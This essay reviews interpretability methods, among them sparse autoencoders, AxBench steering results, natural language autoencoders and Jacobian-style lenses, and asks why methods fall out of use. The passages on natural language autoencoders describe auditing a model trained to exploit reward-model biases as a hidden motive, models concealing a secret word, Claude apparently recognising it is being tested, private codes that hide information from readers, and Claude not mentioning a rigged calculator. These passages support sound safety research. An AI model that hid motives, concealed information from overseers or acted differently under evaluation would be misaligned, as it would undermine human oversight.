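| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The detection result reflects the quality of the labels more than the quality of the dictionaries. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the training examples to choose the best latent, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that the labels often described particular tokens instead of broader ideas, and that this partly explains the poor performance. Detection was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

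However, choosing better latents did not improve steering. Similarly, the linear probe had nearly the best detection score but one of the worst steering scores. A direction that separates texts containing a concept from texts without it does not necessarily make a model write about that concept.

Prompting is a fair baseline for someone who only wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, even though developers train these models to follow instructions. The comparison with difference in means is better evidence about SAEs, because both methods steer by adding a single direction. Difference in means scored 0.239 against the SAE's 0.165 and did better on 59 percent of concepts. That gap is much smaller than the one between the SAE and prompting.

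### Better labels for the latents

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underrated SAEs. Their main change was to label latents using data that people had already tagged. On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted that the post had a given tag if this share passed a threshold. They matched latents to the tags those latents predicted best, and dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that had little effect on the model's output. They kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each of 11 forums.

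On Gemma 2 9B, AxBench reported scores of 0.19 and 0.14 for SAE steering in the two layers it tested, 0.60 and 0.58 for LoRA, and about 1.07 in both layers for prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen plot their scores without listing them, but with labels from several forums, SAE steering scored below prompting and about level with AxBench's LoRA result. Its score would be around 0.6, or three to four times what AxBench reported for SAEs.

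The labels were not the only thing that changed:

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 sampled from labels written by a language model | Tags written by forum users |
| Latents tested | The one belonging to each concept | The 50 best matches per forum |
| Dictionary size | About 16,000 | About 131,000 |
| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Intervention | Add the latent's direction | Hold the latent at a fixed value |
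| Instructions per concept | 10 | 20 |

Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all concepts, which would have put SAEs at a disadvantage. But AxBench reports choosing the strength separately for each concept, so this probably doesn't explain the difference.

The improvement seems to come mainly from the new labels and the choice of latents. Several of the other changes probably don't explain it. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with the original labels, they got scores close to AxBench's, and SAEs with few and many active latents steered about equally well. They also tested their chosen latents with the original labels. These still steered better than random latents, so some of the gain came from finding latents that steer well, regardless of how they are labeled.

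This limits how far the result contradicts AxBench. AxBench tests whether a method can steer towards a given concept, while the reply starts with an SAE and looks for the concepts it handles best. Both results can be true if an SAE has some latents that steer well but often has no good latent for a particular concept. This would also explain why choosing latents with training examples didn't improve steering in AxBench, where the method still had to handle every concept on the list.

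Another weakness of the comparison with LoRA is that Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of running LoRA on their own tags. Prompting improved when they switched to the simpler tags, and LoRA might have improved too. Their method also uses thousands of tagged posts, so it loses the SAE's main advantage of needing no labelled data. A natural control would be to calculate a difference in means from the same posts.

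To avoid tuning on their test data, they developed the method on one layer and seven forums, then also tested it on a second layer and four more forums. The method did not transfer to Llama 3.1 8B, which they could not steer well with a public set of SAEs.

Their examples show how SAE steering still falls short of prompting. With a latent for alcohol turned up, the model correctly answered that "good evening" in French is "bonsoir", but added a warning about excessive drinking and scored 1.5. With a latent for China turned up, it answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing, and scored 0. SAE steering had mostly caught up with prompting on the concept rating alone, and the remaining gap came largely from damage to the rest of the answer. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for products. They consider it more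 useful in research, where turning up a latent is a good test of whether its label is right.

### Whether readable latents steer better

If SAEs with more interpretable latents were also better for steering models, researchers could improve both at once. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they are, using 90 SAEs that covered three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. It measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated interpretation test and steering with AxBench's scoring.

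They then took every possible pair of SAEs and checked whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's τ summarises the result:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Wang and colleagues found a τ of 0.30, which means that the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs. That is better than the 50 percent expected by chance, but not reliable enough for choosing between two SAEs.

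The link was strongest among SAEs with about 50 active latents, where τ was 0.54. With 160 or 320 active latents τ was 0.18, and with 520 or more it was slightly negative, though that could be chance. τ also varied with the SAE's design, from 0.42 for JumpReLU to −0.20 for Gated SAEs. Each of these groups contains only 15 to 18 SAEs, so the differences between them are uncertain. Noise in the interpretability scores, which Chanin later measured, would make a real link look weaker.

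Most latents in an SAE may be useless for steering, and including them could hide a stronger link between interpretability and steering among the useful ones. Wang and colleagues therefore turned up each latent separately, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed, and kept the latents with the largest changes in either direction. This raised steering scores by an average of 53 percent over the best existing way of choosing latents. But the link disappeared, with τ close to 0.

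Like the reply to AxBench, this suggests that poor selection of latents explains part of the early results. It also means that an easy-to-read label is a poor guide to which latents to use for steering. An automated interpretation score measures how well a description predicts when a latent is active. Steering depends on the effect of changing the latent, which the score doesn't measure.

### Discovering concepts nobody specified

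In all of these tests, someone supplies the concept and the method has to detect or produce it. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are the wrong tool for this. If you already know the concept, you can collect examples and train a classifier, or just ask the model. SAEs should be most useful when the researcher is trying to find the concept, as in "what makes people click on a headline?" The concept counts as unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it beforehand, even if it is something familiar, like surprise.

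The faults that make SAEs poor classifiers also matter less for discovery. Suppose a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, but it misses a third of such headlines because of absorption. The latent fails as a protest detector but is still useful as a source of ideas, because the researcher can now label the headlines directly, without the SAE, and check whether the pattern is real.

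Peng and colleagues' best evidence comes from a study of hypothesis generation by Movva and colleagues, which shares some authors with their own paper. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent whole texts), picked the latents that best predicted an outcome such as clicks, and had a language model describe them. They compared this method with asking a language model for hypotheses, with two older statistical methods (topic models and counts of short phrases), and with the same procedure without the SAE. Peng and colleagues report that the SAE's hypotheses were more often statistically significant and that human raters found them more helpful.

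This is the right kind of comparison, since the baselines had the same open-ended task and the hypotheses could prove false. But it tests SAEs as a tool for analysing collections of text. It shows that the latents pick out useful patterns in headlines, which they could do even if the embedding model didn't use those patterns in its computation.

There is less evidence for discovery inside language models. Peng and colleagues point to Anthropic's study of how Claude adds 36 and 59, which found components for "units digit 5" and for sums of roughly 40 plus 50. Researchers probably wouldn't have thought to train a probe for the second. But the study didn't compare methods, so it doesn't show whether a simpler one would have found the same components.

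When researchers have compared interpretability tools with simple baselines, the tools' advantage has sometimes disappeared. Kantamneni and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent that appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels of a well-known grammar dataset. On inspection, the labels were often wrong. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the label for a quarter of them. The team then found the same problem by examining the mistakes of an ordinary logistic regression, so finding it did not require an SAE. In another dataset, the team used latents to discover that text by ChatGPT was more likely than human text to end with a full stop. They could also find this by running the ordinary classifier over a large body of text and looking at where it responded most strongly.

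The SAE still had some advantages. The single latent was better than logistic regression at classifying the mislabelled sentences, though the two were about equally accurate overall. An SAE separates an activation into many parts, while a classifier gives one direction that may mix several patterns. Public SAEs also come with labels, so they are quick to look through. These are reasons to keep SAEs as a convenient way to explore, but they don't show that researchers would miss important things without them.

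### Explanations in plain English

Anthropic has since tried to get both discovery and readability from a different kind of autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) replaced the SAE's list of latents with a few short paragraphs of English. Kantamneni, one of the lead researchers, had also led the study of SAE probes.

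A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V receives an activation x and writes an explanation. The reconstructor R receives only the explanation and tries to recover the activation. Training makes the following error small:

loss = ‖x − R(V(x))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, but gradients can't pass through the verbaliser's choice of words, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It tries several explanations, and training favours those that lead to better reconstructions.

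This loss does not require the explanation to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from that style. Training on the summaries alone gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

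Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they knew some of what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. The NLA's explanations generally became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent. The researchers say that a language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests compare stages of training and don't show that anyone needs an NLA.

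The audit was a better test. Researchers had trained the target, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One such bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find out why the target behaved oddly. It could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, read NLA explanations, inspect SAE latents or search the training data.

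Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data found the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA, and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even if they had other interpretability tools. This is probably the clearest case so far of an interpretability tool beating its baselines at finding something the investigator didn't already know. The result also counts against Peng and colleagues' view, because SAEs did not reliably help with what was plainly a discovery task. They revealed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected those habits. The SAE's training data contained none of the documents that had taught the model about reward-model biases, so a concept this rare may never have got its own latent.

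The NLA had some help that a real auditor might not get. The researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work had already located the relevant concept, and NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. After checking 22 reports by hand, they also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. And because the verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, its weights already contained the secret, so some of what it wrote may have come from them and not from the activation. This is a problem for anyone who treats the text as a reading of that activation, though it may not matter to an auditor who only wants the answer.

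Auditors who could run a simple search of the original pretraining data often found the documents about reward-model biases almost immediately, and adding an NLA gave them no benefit. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors found.

In another comparison, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained verbalisers further so that they could answer specific questions about an activation. Their baseline started from a model trained only to repeat the text just before the activation, a method called PastLens. It was often competitive and took less computing. More NLA training didn't always help, and the version trained only on summaries sometimes did best. They conclude that an NLA is not currently the most practical starting point for this task, though the largest PastLens models sometimes repeated text instead of answering the question.

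In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to conceal a secret word, then had an NLA describe the difference. This revealed the word for most of the models. The result supports using NLAs to compare versions of a model, although a single hidden word is much simpler than a hidden motive.

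### When fluent explanations are invented

Researchers can re-examine an SAE latent that has a bad label, but an NLA generates new text each time, and some of it is false. While explaining an activation from a couplet about a rabbit, one NLA quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses a sentence about an awards ceremony on 9 March 2002 to illustrate the general problem. A verbaliser could output only that somebody held a ceremony, which is true but not very useful, or it could confidently give the wrong date or host.

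Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text and found that a substantial share were false. Claims about general themes were more reliable than those about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

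False details can survive training because they may still help the reconstructor. If a text is about Korea's Joseon dynasty, an explanation that names a king the text never mentions still points towards Korean history, which improves the reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) centrally objects that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. The reconstruction score measures only the identification.

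This matters most for claims about what a model is "thinking", which nobody can check against the input. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, NLA explanations indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test on 26 percent of problems, compared with less than 1 percent of real conversations on claude.ai. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no direct record of whether the model recognised the test, so they checked whether the figure changed as expected. It generally fell when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic and rose when they steered the model towards recognising tests.

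Šekrst and Geld accept that the NLA tracked something that differs between tests and real use. But they point out that an activation representing only artificial wording or a benchmark's format would pass the same checks. A belief about being tested and a reaction to exam-style formatting could have very different effects on a model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that linear probes, or just asking the model afterwards, might detect the same thing. They give reasons to prefer NLAs, including that a deceptive model might lie when asked, but they didn't compare the methods.

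Editing the explanation and checking whether the model's output changes gives stronger evidence. In the couplet, the explanation suggested that Claude was planning to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the explanation to describe a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the results. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though only about half of the attempts worked properly. This shows that the text can be turned into a direction that affects the output, but it doesn't confirm the explanation's other claims.

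Researchers disagree about whether training makes invented details more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that, with the standard training method, explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but contained more and more unsupported details. The second study used Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models instead of Claude, and it used its own measures. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

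It also proposes a remedy called Flow-NLA. The standard reconstructor makes a single best guess, so two explanations get the same reward if they lead to the same guess, even if one fits a much wider range of activations. Flow-NLA instead models the range of activations that fit an explanation. The explanations stayed as useful as before, and unsupported details increased more slowly.

A more serious possibility is that the two copies develop a private code, in which the wording gives the reconstructor information that a human reader wouldn't get from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this by paraphrasing explanations, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the NLAs mostly relied on the ordinary meaning of the text. But all three changes leave false statements in place, so a code that used false statements could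 survive them.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested for such private codes in an artificial setting where the researchers knew exactly what each activation contained. Pairs trained together consistently came to depend on false wording, and two obvious changes to the training didn't fix this. However, a publicly released NLA passed when the researchers tested it by reversing the main claims in its explanations. Private codes are therefore a real risk of this kind of training, but at least some working NLAs seem to have avoided them.

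Anthropic reads the explanations for themes and confirms anything important by another method. In one case, Claude ignored a rigged calculator and reported the right answer to a sum without mentioning that the calculator disagreed. NLA explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer in advance, and an attribution graph supported this. Used this way, an NLA mainly saves time by suggesting where to look, so a fair baseline would be an investigator with the same tools for confirming findings but no NLA. The audit came close to this comparison, and the NLA failed to reveal the motive in at least 85 percent of runs without training data.

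## Why methods fall out of use

Researchers may stop using an interpretability method because a successor does better on the measure they already use, because they now want something the method was never designed to provide, or because they no longer believe the assumption behind it. They also sometimes drop a method that nobody has refuted, and may later return to it. The reason affects how far older results can be trusted. If a better version replaced the method, its results are probably rough but usable, whereas if the assumption was wrong, they may be meaningless.

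### The rise and decline of sparse autoencoders

Potts dates the dominance of SAEs from 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025. It began with Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's demonstration of a model that kept bringing up the bridge. He recalls that when people discussed mechanistic interpretability in that period, they turned out to mean SAEs, as if "carpentry" meant hammers. Junior researchers were baffled when he suggested that other methods might suit some tasks better.

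The closing date is the day the DeepMind team published its disappointing results on harmful requests and announced that SAEs were now a lower priority. Anthropic seemed to move on in the same month, to transcoders and crosscoders. SAEs had improved at what their designers wanted from them, and the newest designs reconstructed activations much better than those of 2023. They declined mainly because DeepMind's researchers now wanted tools that did a practical job, and Anthropic's wanted to trace how a model computes its answer, which an SAE alone doesn't describe.

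Potts thinks the field should never have put so much effort into one method. The mathematical argument for SAEs was shaky, because pressure towards sparsity makes reconstruction worse and because many different dictionaries can fit the same activations equally well. There was little experimental evidence either, so he argues that the rational response was to spread the effort over several approaches.

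The timing makes it hard to test Potts's claim that criticism counted only once insiders made it. AxBench, from his group, appeared in January 2025, two months before the DeepMind report, so people may have changed their minds because negative results were accumulating, whoever reported them. Potts's objection in August 2024 didn't stop the rush, but it contained no results against SAEs. Giving more weight to insiders can also be reasonable, because a team that has spent a year on SAEs knows how to train them well and would have preferred a different result.

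Potts doesn't support his dates with counts of papers or downloads, so they are best read as a record of what people in the field were talking about. Usage figures are hard to find even for newer tools. For example, the model-sharing site Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of *jacobian lens*, a collection of ready-made files for a method from 2026.

SAE research continued. In May 2026, Chanin audited SAEBench, Jørgensen and Hansen defended SAE steering, and *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a fuller way to describe latents. The method uses a latent's encoder direction to find the inputs that activate it and its dictionary direction to find the outputs it promotes. It also accounts for effects that pass through later parts of the model.

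### An earlier case: saliency maps

Saliency maps, usually drawn as heat maps over a photograph, had gone through something similar a few years earlier. They were popular partly because they looked convincing, since a map for a picture of a bird would highlight the bird.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Julius Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) tested whether several kinds of map depend on what a network has learned. One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the output end, and another trained networks on random labels. If a map shows what a network has learned, these changes should alter it a lot. Maps from plain gradients and a method named Grad-CAM did change a lot, but maps from guided backpropagation, another popular method, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without any training.

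Guided backpropagation is the clearest example of a method whose premise turned out to be false. Its users assumed that the maps it produced depended on what the network had learned, but the maps mostly did not. Making them look more sensible could not have fixed this, because an edge detector's output also looks sensible even though it doesn't use the network.

With SAEs, the decline came well before a comparable test. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tested partly random SAEs against fully trained ones, and the fully trained ones did better in most comparisons. So nobody has shown that SAEs fail in the way guided backpropagation did. But both methods became popular before anyone had run a test that they could easily fail.

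Some saliency methods survived. Integrated gradients, introduced in 2017 to make saliency maps, had the best average results in MIB's circuit track. Layer-wise relevance propagation, another technique for drawing heat maps, came back into use in 2026 as part of a tool for interpreting language models.

### Single neurons, dropped and picked up again

Researchers turned away from single neurons after three observations. A neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and a single fact seems to involve many neurons. These were good reasons for discouragement, but they didn't show that reading a model through its neurons was impossible. Shone and Dunlap (2026) set out to retest the three observations in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*.

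Most earlier descriptions of a neuron list the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic looked instead at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the model more likely to output the word "John", in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron is active doesn't mention John.

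In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. When a neuron's output was moved to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The original observation still stands, because the John neuron responds to two unrelated subjects and the 1 percent figure counts only unrelated concepts that appear together. But the new results weaken the conclusion people drew from it, that neurons are the wrong thing to study. In the same month, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire reached a similar verdict in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which calls neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. Their paper accompanies Cammarata's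 essay rejecting superposition. Without superposition, SAEs would lose their premise as well.

Shone and Dunlap also had a tool that earlier researchers lacked, the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic had published only that July. They used it to work out what a neuron's output meant.

### The Jacobian lens and its successors

A lens turns an activation from the middle of a model into a ranked list of words. The older logit lens skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final matrix, which turns the last layer's output into a score for every token. It works well near the end of a model, but its readouts from earlier layers are often meaningless because those layers may use different directions for the same concept.

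Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed a correction. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates what the remaining layers usually do to an activation and applies that first:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a grid of slopes showing how a small change in each number at layer ℓ affects each number at the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix, J_ℓ, per layer. The norm step rescales the numbers, W_U converts them into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the same calculation without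 J_ℓ.

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and W_U takes the score for "the" from the first and the score for "Mars" from the second. For an activation of (3, 1), the logit lens shows "the". But if the later layers usually shrink the first number to a tenth and add its original value to the second, J_ℓ turns (3, 1) into (0.3, 4), and the J-lens shows "Mars" (ignoring the rescaling). Averaging over many prompts separates what the model is generally disposed to say from how it uses a concept in a particular text.

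Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-lens finds only concepts whose name is a single token and that its readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of a model.

Within three months, *R-Lens* (2026) offered a remedy for the noise. It suggested that errors may build up as the slope calculation works backwards through many layers, and it changed the calculation using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. One rule applies to gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the output is 6. The slope is 2 for the first number and 3 for the second, so multiplying each number by its slope credits each with 6, for a total of 12, twice the real output. The rule halves both credits so that they add up to 6. Other rules treat the normalisation and part of the nonlinear function as constants. The changes don't affect the text the model produces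 and add almost no computation.

The comparison used five kinds of prompt, each with an expected unspoken word, similar to tests in the J-lens paper. For "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", the word is "Mars". For the other kinds, it is the English word behind a Spanish question, an idea that a passage evokes without naming, the correct spelling of a misspelled word, or a rhyme for a couplet. The score is how often the expected word is in the lens's top ten, averaged over layers and kinds of prompt. The R-lens scored higher on every model except the smallest of each of the two architectures tested, and its lead grew with model size.

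A word can appear in the top ten without the model using it. *R-Lens* tested for this on 30 two-step questions by removing each lens's direction for the intermediate word from the activations and measuring how far the model's accuracy fell. On nearly all models, it fell much further with the R-lens directions. The paper also trained probes to tell ten concepts apart. These mostly succeeded at earlier layers than either lens, but a probe needs someone to name the concepts first. For a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens only at layer 14. Most concepts eventually appear in the J-lens, so *R-Lens* recommends the R-lens mainly for following a computation from layer to layer.

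Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates* that October. The J-lens gives every token position equal weight when it averages their slopes, so very noisy positions can hide a real effect. For example, if nine positions have a slope of 1 and a tenth has a slope of −9, the average is 0. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group, and learns weights whose main effect is to discard the bad groups. It also adopts the R-lens rules and filters out spurious words.

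Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that, across their tests, the J++ lens brings out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. They ask readers to treat the result as they would one a colleague mentioned at a lab meeting. Some of the gain could come from the J++ lens's filter alone, since deleting junk from a list of likely words moves the expected word up. A fair comparison would apply the same filter to all three lenses.

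The three lenses are an unusually clear example of one method replacing another on the same measure. All three are meant to reveal the same kind of unspoken word. Each has one matrix per layer, so users can rerun old experiments with a newer lens.

But the ranking may not hold on every model. *J-Lens* (2026) attempted a replication on GPT-2 and found that the J-lens beat the logit lens at none of 11 layers in the small version and one of 23 in the medium version. It first used only 30 sequences of text to calculate the J-lens, but using 150 barely changed the result on the small version. The R-lens also gave no benefit on the smallest models. Together, these results suggest that the newer lenses are only worthwhile on fairly large models.

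More variants followed. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes one for concepts that take more than one word. By late November, mischief (2026) had drawn a family tree of lenses in *the logit lens zoo*, which also refers readers to a decision table for choosing a lens and to a benchmark, WorkspaceBench. Lens developers thus had a shared benchmark within five months of the J-lens paper, whereas SAE developers had waited more than a year for SAEBench.

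### Possible causes

Weak early baselines are the cause with the most direct evidence. Eight months after Golden Gate Claude, AxBench compared SAE steering with prompting and found that prompting easily beat it. When Kantamneni and colleagues used a better baseline, more than half of the apparent wins for one kind of SAE probe disappeared. A method's reputation can therefore rise and fall without any change to the method. Earlier comparisons might not have prevented the rush to SAEs, because much of the appeal of SAEs was that they could find features nobody had specified, which prompting can't do.

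Noisy scores can produce a series of winners without any progress. If an incumbent and five newcomers are equally good and each gets one noisy score, the chance that a newcomer scores highest is five in six. Chanin's audit shows that many scores are too noisy to separate similar SAEs, so some published wins may well have been luck, but it doesn't show how many. Noise is a poor explanation for the decline of SAEs as a group, because prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE steering on AxBench.

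Changes of goal are easy to document because DeepMind and Anthropic both announced theirs. Their effect on which methods fall out of use is harder to establish, since disappointment with SAEs was already one reason for DeepMind's change. It is too early to tell which methods Anthropic's newer priorities will displace.

A method's success can also depend on the models under study, which keep changing. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model used in much early work, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were. Potts suggests, as a personal opinion, that the gated MLPs in newer language models already work somewhat like SAEs, which would reduce the need for a separate SAE. But new models can't explain why SAEs declined in early 2025, because the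 main negative results came from Gemma 2, the model family for which DeepMind had built its public SAEs the year before.

New models make SAEs expensive to maintain because a dictionary fits only the model it came from. Potts estimates that training Gemma Scope cost $210,000 to $350,000. He starts from its developers' statement that they used over 20 percent of the computing that went into training GPT-3, or about 6.3 × 10²² operations. At an assumed 10¹⁴ operations a second, this would take one chip 175,000 hours, which he prices at cloud rates of $1.20 to $2.00 an hour. The estimate leaves out the cost of running Gemma to produce the activations and of storing about 20 pebibytes of them (more than 22 million gigabytes). Potts adds that his assumed speed may be too high, in which case the training cost more.

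Lenses take far less compute to produce than Gemma Scope. A lens also fits only one set of weights, so *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* uses a separate calculation for each of 24 stages of one model's training. But *JLence* reproduces the J-lens method in a few hundred lines of code and runs it on a single Mac, on models of up to 9 billion parameters. The comparison somewhat overstates the lenses' advantage, because Gemma Scope covers many layers and dictionary sizes and can include concepts with no one-word name.

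Lenses take few resources to make, which probably helps explain why three appeared in about three months. SAEs take many more, and this could either shorten or extend their use. It discourages people from training SAEs for every new model, but it also encourages them to keep using the ones they have. Many SAE studies from 2026 still use Gemma 2, a 2024 model, probably in part because trained SAEs for it are free.

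A few laboratories clearly influence the field, though it is hard to measure how much. Both of Potts's dates for the SAE period are days when a large laboratory made an announcement. A single Anthropic paper started the work on Jacobian lenses, and within months outsiders had produced improvements, replications and ready-made files. This time Anthropic sought outside scrutiny, asking Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, for the public assessment in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. His commentary, which also appears in a collection with those of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, includes an independent replication of some findings on an open-weight model. That is a better start than Golden Gate Claude had, although Nanda's laboratory is one of the few others with comparable influence.

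The J-lens was also easy to try, so its quick uptake doesn't prove that researchers were following a famous name. A better test would be how quickly researchers took up a similar method from a group with little influence. The closest case is SPINE, a 2017 forerunner of SAEs that gets little credit. But it appeared before large language models existed, so it may have been neglected for other reasons.

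AI agents have made some experiments less time-consuming for people to run. In *J-space, open models*, Elie describes asking Anthropic's model Fable for ideas about the J-lens and then letting it run the experiments almost autonomously on a computing cluster. Among other things, the project measured how far ahead in a text the lens's directions can steer a model and when they form during training. Elie would never have had time to do this without the agent, but is not an expert in the field and warns that the experimental design may not make sense to one.

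This is one person's account of extending a method, not replacing it. Agents also can't have started the fast turnover, because SAEs went through six designs before March 2025, when AI systems could not yet run projects like this. Agents may speed up the turnover by making variants easy to produce. They could equally bring back methods that people dropped because the work was too laborious. Tigges and colleagues already use agents to describe neurons, a job that would take people far too long in a large model.

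## What knowledge outlasts the methods

A field can replace its methods every few months and still make progress if its findings are durable, meaning that they still hold when researchers replace the tools that produced them. For example, astronomers have replaced Galileo's telescope many times, and the newer telescopes still show the moons of Jupiter that he discovered.

The new tool has to be different enough that it won't repeat the old one's mistakes. Training a second SAE from new random weights is a weak check, because absorption can make both SAEs miss the same cases. Ablating parts of the network is a better check, since it doesn't depend on the SAE's loss. The finding also has to be specific enough for a new tool to contradict it. "Language models represent places" is so vague that almost no tool would.

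### Findings that predate SAEs

Induction heads pass this test well. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head attends to the token that followed the first "A" and makes "B" more likely. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds information about the previous token to each position.

Researchers at Anthropic first worked out how induction heads work in 2021 by reading the weights of small transformers without MLPs. A year later they looked for induction heads in larger models using other evidence, including attention patterns, ablations and a sudden improvement during training. They described their evidence for the largest models as indirect.

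Some of the best support comes from outside interpretability research. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) credits the discovery of induction heads with improving H3 and BASED, two language model designs that rely much less on ordinary attention. H3's developers tested designs on small copying tasks, one of them modelled on induction heads, and changed the architecture until it could do them. The resulting model was better at predicting ordinary text, which would have been a strange coincidence if induction heads were a by-product of how Anthropic studied attention.

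Another durable finding is that linear probes can often read a property from a model's activations with a simple linear rule. On AxBench, three linear methods detected concepts about equally well, and researchers at different laboratories have had similar success on other models and tasks.

The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, that features are directions and a longer vector means a stronger feature. This hypothesis is in more doubt. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending only on its length. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, added together, steer towards an unrelated one.

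Hewitt's result shows that a network can react to a direction in ways the hypothesis rules out. Hewitt trained the vectors to produce these reactions, so ordinary steering vectors may not produce them. Hewitt agrees that linear probes and steering work well, but advises researchers to rely on strong tests of each intervention rather than on the theory.

Activation swapping, a technique rather than a finding, has outlasted several theories about what to swap. Researchers used it on attention heads in 2022 and later on SAE latents and learned directions, and Shone and Dunlap moved the outputs of neurons between layers in 2026. It has probably lasted because it needs only a network and something to swap, not an assumption about what features are. Its results are less durable. Miller and colleagues found that the same circuit can score well or badly depending on which activations researchers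 swap in and where.

Later work supports part of the 2022 account of the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small. The original study used ablations and swaps on whole attention heads to argue that the model keeps track of where the repeated name appears. Makelov and colleagues and their critics later searched for this information using learned directions, and both found it in the residual stream, where the circuit implied it should be. Their method also swaps activations, so it isn't fully independent of the original one. The exact list of more than two dozen heads is less certain because it depends on the ablation used.

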